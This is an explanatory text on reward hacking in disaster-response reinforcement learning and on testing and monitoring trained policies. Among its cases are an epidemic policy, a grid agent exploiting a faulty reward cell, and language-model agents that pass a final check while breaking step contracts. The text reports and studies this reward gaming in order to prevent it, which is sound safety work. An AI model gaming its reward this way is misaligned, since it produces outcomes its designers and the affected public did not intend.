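Reward hacking has occurred in simulated epidemics. Pan and colleagues used a COVID-19 simulator with a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, the policy received test results, but not the true number of infections, and raised, lowered or kept the level of restrictions, which had five stages. The true reward combined public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy reward left out political cost.

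The researchers trained networks of many sizes on this proxy and scored them on the true reward. Larger networks earned more proxy reward, but beyond a certain size the true reward fell sharply. The larger policy imposed restrictions much earlier, while intensive care units were still fairly empty. This kept hospital load and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because the public may not accept restrictions without visible signs of an epidemic, and enforcing them could cause unrest.

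Many epidemiologists might call the same behaviour a success, since the larger policy did better on health and on the economy. Whether it did harm depends on the political term, which the researchers wrote themselves. A practical argument for including the term is that real people may ignore a rule they see no reason for, whereas the simulated population changes its behaviour when the rules change. Early restrictions would then bring the drawbacks without the benefit. But a government that waits until the public is frightened may act too late. An elected government or a health authority should decide between these approaches, and a designer who sets the weight of the political term has already made part of that decision.

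Which reward is called "true" depends on the researcher, as two uses of a simulator of diabetes treatment show. Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same simulator but treat health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy.

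Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulators. Five led to reward hacking, producing policies that did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. In the epidemic simulator, giving too little weight to health did not lead to hacking. Policies trained there without the political term did not benefit from the better information that came from testing more people at random. They earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward.

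Behaviour can change suddenly as networks get larger, so an agency could test a small network, find nothing wrong, and get quite different behaviour from a larger one trained on the same reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often each detector ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the epidemic task, two detectors based on the average difference scored 45 and 60 per cent. A third, based on the range of differences, scored 88 per cent there but only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. The epidemic task contained just 13 policies, so all of these figures are rough.

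### When a good proxy stops working

Even carefully chosen proxies can lead to hacking. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, hacking occurred despite a strong positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why by examining where the correlation holds.

Their definition starts from a *base policy*, such as current practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes proxies that lacked this correlation from the start. It also sets a clear threshold, because an agency should not replace its current policy with one that does worse.

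On a normal highway, for example, journeys are short when average speed is high. This correlation fails when a car stops on the ramp indefinitely, but human drivers almost never do this, so data on normal driving would not reveal the problem. Training on the proxy moves the policy towards such cases because there it can earn a lot of proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose keeping the new policy close to the situations that the base policy visits. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

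true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The correlation is r. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus one.

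Suppose governments kept the strictest restrictions on 10 per cent of days, and a new policy does so on 50 per cent. If nothing else about the mix of situations changes, χ² is about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If governments had used the strictest restrictions on only 1 per cent of days, the proxy would have to rise by about 3 standard deviations. If they had never used them, χ² would be infinite, and the bound would not guarantee an improvement however much the proxy rose.

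In practice, a second network learns to distinguish the situations the new policy reaches from those the base policy reaches, and the training algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward when they are easy to tell apart. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in the same epidemic simulator, again leaving political cost out of the proxy. Their base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used during the pandemic.

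| How the policy was produced | True reward (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 |
| Training on the proxy alone | −29.57 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −12.20 to −12.29 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | −10.24 to −11.73 |
| Training on the true reward | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy that scored much worse than past practice on this measure. If the two rewards differ only in the political term, that term accounts for the entire drop in score, so the result is not evidence that more people would have become ill.

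A penalty on actions alone prevented the damage but brought almost no improvement. A policy can differ only slightly from past practice each day and still, after many days, reach a situation that past practice would never have produced. The penalty on situations worked better because it measures where the policy ends up.

Even so, the best of these policies achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The table shows results for the best penalty strength of each type. The researchers could pick that strength because they knew the true reward, but an agency would have to guess it. In one version of the method, a penalty strength of 0.012 gave a true reward of −10.60, while half that strength gave −58.08, far worse than using no penalty.

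The method offers the most protection where current practice already works fairly well, and it is more limited in a new kind of disaster. The bound compares two policies in the same simulator, and the correlation comes from the situations that past practice produced there. In an epidemic of a different disease, both the bound and the correlation could be wrong. A penalty during training also can't keep a finished policy in familiar situations once an unfamiliar disaster has begun. If the disease spreads before people have symptoms, the best response may be to impose restrictions earlier than any government has before, which the penalty discourages.

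### Good results from bad steps

A reward based only on the final outcome can also teach a policy to break rules along the way. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *GeoDisaster*, using language models that analyse disasters rather than policies that steer equipment. Their 2,921 tasks include finding routes around floods and counting damaged buildings in satellite images. A coordinator model assigns work to three specialists, which have 18 mapping and analysis tools between them.

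Suppose a specialist proposes an evacuation route without checking the flood map, but the run succeeds because a later step happens to replace the route with a dry one. If every step in a successful run earns the same reward, training makes the specialist more likely to skip the flood map, and next time a later step may not correct the route.

Hasan and colleagues therefore give each specialist a "contract" that specifies what it must produce, in what form and from what evidence. A program checks every step against the contract, and the reward combines the share of checks passed, the final result and a penalty for wasted steps. In tests, the fully trained system scored 94.2 per cent for task success but 88.9 per cent for satisfying its contracts. If both figures are shares of runs, at least 5 per cent of runs succeeded while violating a contract. Another language model did the scoring, so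 small differences may not mean much.

The step-by-step reward had little effect on rule-breaking. Contract satisfaction was already 88.2 per cent after the researchers trained the models on corrected examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it by less than one percentage point, although the accuracy of the answers rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The checks also cover only what a program can verify. A contract can require a flood map, but if the map is out of date, a specialist that follows every rule can still direct people into flooded areas.

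For a firefighting policy, the equivalent would be to check every order as well as the final damage. The agency may not want to encourage a crew to drive through a closed road, even if the crew puts out the fire.

### Screening what a policy learns from

Another recent remedy works on individual experiences before a policy can learn from them. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start by training an agent on data that contain no reward hacking. The agent learns to predict rewards and long-term returns from these data. When a later experience brings a reward that differs markedly from the prediction, the method runs a test:

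1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It estimates how well each copy would do, using the agent's current predictions of reward.
3. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it does worse.

In one test grid, an agent earns a point for pushing a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives five points each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent learned to keep stepping on the cell, which pushed the box down. The screened agent predicted that this would lead to worse results by its existing standards, so it rejected the experience and kept pushing the box up. Across four such grids and three simulated robots, the method achieved about the same true performance as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

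This method could help with a faulty sensor that reports a fire as out whenever smoke covers it, if the agent has another way to estimate the fire's true state. In a similar test, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the method worked only when the researchers gave it an accurate model of which plants were dry.

Opryshko and colleagues' method would not help with the Palisades formula, because the low weight on deaths applies from the first simulated fire, so the agent would learn it as normal and not reject it. They acknowledge this limit and describe the method as a complement to better reward design. They also built it for algorithms that store and reuse old experiences, but the firefighting, flood and charging-truck policies all use PPO, which trains on each batch and then discards it.

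Opryshko and colleagues argue that the penalty proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues is often too blunt. In four grids, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank the best policy above both a cautious policy and a reward-hacking one. In one grid, no such strength existed in any of ten training runs, and in the others the result depended on how they measured the difference between policies. The test is demanding, though, because Laidlaw and colleagues aim to improve on the base policy and don't promise to find the best one.

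### Fixed limits or people's preferences

Designers can avoid some trade-offs by setting fixed limits. Lischka and Kulcsár's program gives zero probability to any stop that would overfill a bus or bring it back to the shelter too late, so it can't break either limit to pick up more passengers. The Venice flood policy works within similar limits, because the city's emergency plan sets when officers must issue an alert or order an evacuation, whatever the policy recommends about sandbags.

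Officers can read and debate such rules more easily than a weight of 0.25 divided by 300,000. But as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. Someone has to think of each rule in advance, and a disaster may make a rule impossible to follow. In the Pyrenees, most fires escaped whatever the fleet did, so a rule that no fire may leave the map would give a policy no guidance. The designers would need a second rule for choosing among failures.

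A limit on average losses doesn't remove the trade-off either. Suppose an agency wants to save as much forest as possible while keeping expected deaths below d. A standard training method subtracts λ points for each expected death, and raises λ until expected deaths fall below d. The final value of λ is an exchange rate between forest and lives, like the 33 deaths per hectare in Palisades. But here the agency chose a number of deaths it was prepared to defend in public, and the exchange rate followed from that.

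The alternative is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. Designers show them pairs of simulated disasters and fit a reward R to their answers, usually with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If 88 per cent of people prefer outcome A, the fitted reward puts A about two points above B. With enough pairs, the answers show how much forest people would give up to save a house, without anyone having to name a figure. A fire service could test an existing formula the same way. It could show its officers two outcomes that the Palisades formula scores equally, such as one with an extra burnt hectare and one with 33 extra deaths, and a small survey would be enough to show that officers don't consider them equal.

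A reward fitted to people's answers is still a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a fitted reward with a small average error in the situations people judged correlates well with the true reward there. It may be badly wrong in other situations, and they note that learned rewards often fail this way. They also tested the problem in a language model, using a small learned reward as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training on the small one alone cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9. They did not train on the larger reward, because they found that a model could hack it too.

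For disasters, the pairs people compare would have to include rare and terrible outcomes, which are the hardest to judge from a description. The answers also depend on who gives them. Townspeople, forest owners and people living downwind of the smoke would probably rank the same fires differently, and a reward fitted to their combined answers would favour whichever group had answered the most questions.

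## Testing a policy before it is used

An agency that has chosen a reward and trained a policy still needs to know how often the policy will fail. The simplest test is to run the policy on many randomly drawn fires and count how often it fails.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the policy loses none of 1,000 fires in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. At p = 0.3 per cent, this chance is about 5 per cent, so the test rules out higher failure rates with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. A policy that loses one fire in 1,000 on average still has a 37 per cent chance of losing none. As a rule of thumb, if a policy loses no fires, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is three divided by the number of fires.

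When some test fires escape, the calculation gives a range for the true failure rate. The Palisades policy let 19 of 1,000 fires escape in Palisades, so its true failure rate there is between roughly 1.2 and 2.9 per cent. Both calculations apply only to the conditions from which the test fires came, and the same policy failed to contain almost 94 per cent of fires in the Pyrenees. They are also valid only if the designers did not use the test fires to develop the policy. If the designers keep adjusting a policy until it passes a test on the same 1,000 fires, those fires have become training data and neither calculation applies.

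When failures are rare, testing an agent can take longer than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so it takes about 330,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

Measuring the failure rate takes longer still, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate. About 100 failures are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 per cent of its value. For a robot policy that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs, according to *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026). That is nearly twice as many episodes as each firefighting policy needed for training.

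Faster methods choose their tests instead of drawing them at random. The right method depends on the goal. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. A second learner, the tester, controls the system's surroundings and earns reward when the system fails. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method, which for a firefighting policy would work like this:

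1. The test team freezes the policy and defines a failure, such as fire reaching a village.
2. It lists the events that the tester may cause, such as wind shifts, new ignitions or equipment faults, and gives each a probability.
3. At every step of a simulated fire, the tester picks an event, the policy responds and the simulator moves on.
4. The tester's reward at each step is the logarithm of the event's probability. This is a small penalty for common events and a large one for rare events.
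5. At the end, the tester earns a bonus if the policy failed. Otherwise it pays a penalty that grows with the distance from failure.
6. After many fires, the team examines the best path that the tester found.

The rewards use logarithms because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its events, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely.

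Suppose a village stands in one cell of the ten-by-ten grid and a fire lasts six steps. At each step, the tester chooses among nothing unusual (probability 0.90), a change of wind (0.08) and a broken pump (0.02). The tester earns 20 points if the village burns, and otherwise loses a point for every cell between the fire and the village.

| Events chosen by the tester | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
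|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Fire stops two cells away | −0.6 | −2 | −2.6 |
| Wind changes three times | Village burns | −7.9 | +20 | 12.1 |
| Wind changes once, then a pump breaks | Village burns | −6.9 | +20 | 13.1 |

The third path has the highest total. Its probability is about one in 1,000, nearly three times that of the second path. The designers have a specific weakness to fix, for example by including broken pumps in training.

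The size of the bonus matters because, without the 20 points, the tester would do best by causing nothing unusual and would never burn the village. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) similarly warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a tester rewarded for likely events may learn to cause only those events and never find a failure.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The search worked by setting the simulator's random seed, so it needed no access to the system's code or internal state. An agency could therefore use the method on a product whose vendor keeps the network secret, as long as the product runs in a simulator.

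In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck and let the tester add errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. After 1,000 training runs, the tester caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs.

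These results are consistent, because the clean record puts the collision rate under random errors at no more than about 0.15 per cent, while the 94.6 per cent applies to errors chosen to cause a crash. The chosen errors were far less likely than those in the random runs and tended to follow a single pattern. A second method, which trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused a collision in only about 3 per cent of its runs, but its errors were more varied and about as likely as those in random testing. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable by the end because the truck could not brake hard enough to stop in time.

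A stress test may find no failures because its tester is poor. When Warner and colleagues tuned their tester, the share of runs that ended in a collision varied from 3 to 96 per cent depending only on the tester's learning rate.

A tester with too much power can make any system fail, like the opponent that controlled the wind in the drone-landing study, and such failures reveal little about the policy. Sitorus and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a ship's collision-avoidance system against two other ships controlled by a tester. They limited how sharply the other ships could turn and penalised abrupt changes of course. The tester still caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used to train it. A version without memory caused collisions in 58, which suggests that memory helps when a tester can observe only part of the system.

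### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Stress testing can show how a policy fails, but it doesn't measure how often. *Importance sampling* does, by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Each failure counts with a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed tests

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is how often condition x occurs in reality, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the tests.

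Suppose 1 per cent of fires burn in extreme wind, and a policy fails on 10 per cent of those and no others. Its true failure rate is then 0.1 per cent. A random test of 1,000 fires would include about ten in extreme wind and, on average, one failure.

If the team instead runs half of its 1,000 tests in extreme wind, it will see about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1 per cent. This estimate is correct on average, and random testing would need more than 50,000 fires to be as precise. The team can also update the estimate without new tests. If extreme wind becomes three times as common, the weight of each failure triples and the estimated failure rate rises to 0.3 per cent.

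The method is less reliable when the team is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. Fires in ordinary wind have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or almost 2, because they make up a smaller share of the tests than of real fires. One unexpected failure among them would triple the estimate. If the team never tests ordinary wind, the estimate leaves out failures there, however many tests the team runs.

Uesato and colleagues found a way to identify dangerous conditions for a finished policy that almost never fails. Versions of the policy from partway through training fail much more often. The researchers trained a second network on those failures to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then concentrated their tests on those conditions. This cut the typical number of episodes needed to find a fall by the humanoid from 110,000 to 33, and to find a crash by a simulated racing car from 1,000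 to 5.

Using the failures of a policy's earlier versions to guide the search for new ones works only if the finished policy fails in similar ways. A firefighting policy may lose fires early in training because it sends aircraft to the wrong flank, and later only because it relies on a shortcut it has since learned. The early failures would then lead testers to search among the wrong fires.

### Mutating test cases

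*Fuzzing* is an automated search that makes small changes to test cases. A program might take a simulated fire that the policy barely contained, move the ignition point by one cell, raise the wind slightly and run the simulation again. It keeps the most promising variants and then changes those. Software engineers have long used fuzzing to find bugs, and several groups have adapted it to reinforcement learning.

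*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods with random testing on three trained agents: a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and a self-driving car in a detailed city simulator. In random tests, the agents failed 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of the time. Each method had 12 hours per agent, and the researchers ran the whole comparison five times. The table shows the average number of distinct failures. Two failures count as distinct if they differ in the starting case or the agent's path.

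| Method | How it chooses tests | Valley car | Walking robot | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Fast mutation with light guidance | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Seeks failures with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual cases with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Favours unfamiliar situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
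| SeqDivFuzz | Stops tests that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzing methods on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it ran so many tests. Guided testing helped more in city driving, where each method could run only about 2,000 tests in 12 hours. A detailed disaster simulator might also be slow. However, the driving results for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied between runs by more than half their average, so the ranking of methods on that task is uncertain.

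The method that found the most failures didn't find the widest range of them. In city driving, the failures from MDPFuzz fell into two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. The starting cases that led to failures also differed almost entirely between methods. An agency that uses only one method can therefore miss most of the failures the others would find.

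Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test. This rule removes impossible tests, such as fires too large for any policy to contain, but it also removes every failure that the two policies share. For example, if both learned in simulators where the fire never jumps a river, both may leave the far bank undefended, and the check would discard that failure.

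The researchers then retrained the walking robot on the failures that each method had found. After retraining on QDFuzz's failures, the robot failed 42 per cent less often when tested again with QDFuzz, but MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more failures than before and random testing found 15 per cent more. Only retraining on the failures from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced failures under all six methods, by between 2 and 80 per cent. A repaired policy therefore needs a new test with a method that was not used in the repair.

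### Looking for dangerous orders

Automated searches for failures need a definition of failure. In *hazard analysis*, people first decide what must not happen. One established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures to control a system rather than as a series of component failures. This suits a trained policy, which can cause an accident while every part works as designed. But STPA normally examines a system's control components one by one, and a neural network has no separate components for navigation or obstacle avoidance.

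Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method by dividing the mission instead of the network:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the limits that the system must respect.
2. It splits the mission into phases and tests the trained policy on each one separately.
3. For each phase, it asks how the policy's actions could be unsafe.
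4. It adds disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays, and studies the failures to learn why unsafe actions occur.
5. It turns the findings into limits on use and changes to training, and then repeats the analysis.

In the third step, the team considers four kinds of unsafe action: not taking a necessary action, taking an action in the wrong situation, taking it at the wrong time, and taking it too weakly or stopping too soon. A firefighting policy might, for example, never order a crew to withdraw, drop water on a road full of evacuees, start a firebreak too late, or send the aircraft home before the fire is out.

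The case study is a simulated delivery drone that must fly through a forest and land. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it with PPO for 20 million steps. They then tested how well it flew around a tree, running 20 episodes at each wind speed.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Most failures occurred because it avoided obstacles too weakly, although in wind it sometimes also reacted too strongly.

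The analysis also found that, in still air, the drone passed the single tree every time but came closer to it than the required 25 centimetres. A test that counted only collisions and completed flights would have given it a perfect score. However, an earlier presentation of the case study gives the same success rate but marks the minimum distance as maintained.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. Twenty episodes are too few to support this. A drone that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and one that succeeds in 19 could fail more than one time in five. Hazard analysis can identify which conditions to test, but each condition still needs enough episodes to measure the failure rate.

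The earlier presentation places this analysis within a longer process. At the Systems Engineering Research Center in September 2025, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, set out seven stages:

1. Set the requirements.
2. Choose the algorithm and build the simulator.
3. Write the reward, the costs and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
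5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the trained policies and decide which qualify.
7. Integrate the chosen policy into the full system and use it.

The team repeats the middle stages for each algorithm, and adds new requirements as it learns from using the policy. Because the team sets the requirements before the reward, it can check the policy against something other than the reward. For example, an agency could require that no crew loses its escape route, and test for this even if the reward measures only burnt land.

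In the drone example, adding wind to training raised the success rate in wind from 55 to 95 per cent. The presentation gives no results for the retrained drone in other conditions, so it doesn't show whether the repair caused new failures, as some repairs to the walking robot did.

### Running the same fire again

A failed test doesn't show which decision caused the failure. If a fire escapes after eight units have each made dozens of decisions, the cause may be one bad decision or an unlucky gust of wind. FLARE, the wildfire simulator with eight firefighting units, can separate the two by replaying a fire. It can save the complete situation at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, then change one unit's decision and run the fire again with the same random events.

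*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* measures each unit's contribution by running the same step twice, once with the unit's firefighting and once without it. The difference in burning is the unit's credit. If an aircraft drops water where a ground crew has already done the same job, the aircraft's credit is zero.

In a test under earlier rules, using separate random events in the two runs instead of the same ones made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. In almost half of the measurements, firefighting then appeared to have made the fire worse, which is impossible in this simulator.

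The measured credit also improved training. The comparison used multi-agent PPO, with eight training runs for each type of reward and 30 new test fires. The burn score is how long cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Reward for each unit | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Same team reward for all units | 26.6% |
| Number of cells treated at or near the fire | 24.7% |
| Credit measured by replay | 20.9% |

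Replay credit beat both of the other rewards in all eight pairs of runs.

The more important result for testing is that critics, the networks that estimate future return, may predict a fire's outcome accurately but be badly wrong about which unit's work mattered. A critic can also estimate each unit's credit without any replays, but this approach scored 27.0 per cent, no better than the shared reward. Four of these critics explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

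Even 256 replays of each action were not enough to rank one unit's options reliably, because a single action usually changes the outcome much less than chance does. One-step credit also misses delayed benefits, such as a firebreak that stops the fire an hour later. Replay includes only the simulator's random events, so it can't show what would have happened in a real fire. The paper warns against using its results to guide real firefighting.

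### What each test can miss

No single test covers every kind of failure, so an agency needs to combine several. The examples below show what each method could miss when testing a firefighting policy.

| Method | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random fires | A fault that appears in one fire in 10,000, which such a test misses nine times out of ten |
| Adaptive stress testing | A second way to lose the village, once the tester has settled on the first |
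| Importance sampling | A fault in mild weather, if nearly all the tests use extreme weather |
| Fuzzing | A fault that appears only in fires very different from the starting cases |
| RL-STPA | A hazard that nobody on the team thought of |
| Replay | A bad order in a fire that nobody chose to replay |

The results of the automated searches also depend on how the team defines failure. If failure means that the fire leaves the map, the search receives no bonus for finding a fire that stays on the map and kills a hundred residents. Using the policy's own reward to define failure would carry any flaw in that reward into the test.

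More computation cannot reveal a failure that the simulator cannot represent. The truck's tester could change only the apparent position of the nearest vehicle, so it could not find a collision caused by a wrong estimate of speed. A million tests in the firefighting simulator would not show what the policy does when smoke grounds half the fleet, or when a fire spreads faster than the simulator predicts.

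Hazard analysis can identify dangers that the simulator leaves out, because its first step is done on paper. For example, a pilot can point out that smoke closes airports even if the simulator has no smoke. The team can then add closures to the simulator and repeat the tests, or rehearse a closure in a field exercise with real crews and no fire. If the team can do neither, it can forbid use of the policy when an airport closes.

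## Automatic checks and fallbacks during use

A ban on using the policy when an airport closes works only if somebody notices the closure and has another plan ready. Software can do part of this during a fire. A monitor can check whether conditions still resemble those in training, and a shield can block orders that break a written rule. Both need a fallback: a person, plan or simpler policy that takes over when the agency no longer trusts the learned policy.

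### Three ways to detect unfamiliar conditions

*Ensemble disagreement* compares the predictions of several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. Each network might predict where the fire will be in ten minutes, and the monitor measures how much the predictions vary. The predictions tend to be similar in familiar conditions and to diverge elsewhere, so Kenton and colleagues could use the spread of five estimates to predict an agent's falls into lava. The method misses a danger when all the networks make the same mistake, for instance if they all trained in a simulator where fire never jumps a river.

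An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it is trained only on normal conditions, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, and averaging the error over the whole map can hide a small but important change, such as a new fire behind the crews that cuts off their escape but alters only one cell in a hundred.

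The third method measures the distance from the training data. A common version is the *Mahalanobis distance*, usually squared:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current set of readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ records how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together. Suppose hot days in training were usually dry, with a correlation of −0.8 between temperature and humidity. An afternoon with temperature two standard deviations above average and humidity two below scores 4.4. An afternoon with both two standard deviations above average scores 40, because that combination was very rare in training.

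This score measures distance from the average, which may be far from any training example. If half the training fires started at the northern edge of the map and half at the southern edge, a fire in the middle scores close to zero, although no training fire started there.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, a third of the way into further flights. The table shows averages over all nine faults. The second column gives the chance that a detector scores a faulty moment higher than a normal one; guessing would give 50 per cent. A fault that a detector never caught counts as a delay of 334 steps, the maximum.

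| Detector | Faulty moment scores higher | False alarms when set to catch 95% of faulty moments | Delay at its usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 72% | 64% | 132 steps |
| Autoencoder | 71% | 67% | 130 steps |
| Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 74% | 109 steps |
| Error in predicting the next state | 87% | 38% | 272 steps |

The last detector predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happened. It was the best at separating faulty from normal moments, but it raised the alarm late because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from normal flights. Delayed sensor readings were among the hardest faults to detect because each reading looks normal on its own. Even the best detector had a false-alarm rate of 85 per cent on them. This weakness matters because late maps are common in real fires, but error rates for a fire can't be estimated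 from tests of one policy in one game.

Newer detection signals don't always help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing how likely each change is forwards and in reverse would improve detection, and found that it did not. It recommends testing detectors on kinds of fault that weren't used to design them.

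### Switching to a simple rule

An early test of switching came from video streaming. Pensieve is a deep RL policy that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a video. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) trained a separate version of Pensieve on each of six sets of network conditions and tested every version on all six. Under the conditions it was trained on, Pensieve beat a simple rule based on how much video the player has in reserve, but under the others it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

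The researchers then added a monitor that switched to the rule after repeated warnings. They tried three versions: one compared recent download speeds with those in training, and the others measured disagreement among five policies or five critics. All three improved the average and worst results on unfamiliar networks, and comparing download speeds improved both the most. With the five policies, the average was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained policies learn different but equally good strategies and so disagree even on familiar networks, which means the threshold has to be too high to catch real problems.

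This protection reduced performance on familiar networks, where the monitored versions did worse than Pensieve alone, though still better than the rule.

A needless switch slightly lowers a viewer's picture quality, but it could do much more harm to a fire service. None of the three firefighting policies had trained on the island of Salamis, so a perfect novelty detector would have flagged them all there and handed every fire to the fixed rule, which scored 0.588. The switch would have raised the Palisades policy's score by 0.207, but lowered the Pyrenees policy's by 0.197 and the two-place policy's by 0.236, because the latter two handled the island better than the rule did.

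The threshold could instead depend on how badly the policy performs. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power-grid controller whose designers ran the policy in a separate test environment and marked the states where it did much worse than a reference optimal policy. They then set the threshold so that the monitor would miss only a chosen share of those states. Nobody has an optimal policy for wildfires, but an agency could mark the simulated states where its policy does worse than its fallback.

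### Seven false alarms per fire

If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar states, it will raise about seven needless alarms over the 144 decisions of a full-length simulated fire (0.05 × 144 = 7.2). For it to average one needless alarm in ten fires, that rate would have to be below 0.07 per cent. At the 64 per cent rate of ensemble disagreement in the lander test, it would raise about 92 per fire.

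Rotman and colleagues reduced false alarms by waiting for several warnings in a row. If errors were independent, waiting for three would cut false alarms from seven per fire to about one in every 56 fires. But errors often occur together, since one unusually hot afternoon can push many readings over the threshold. With a decision every ten minutes, waiting for three warnings also delays a true alarm by 20 minutes. In that time, a fire moving at one kilometre an hour covers about 330 metres.

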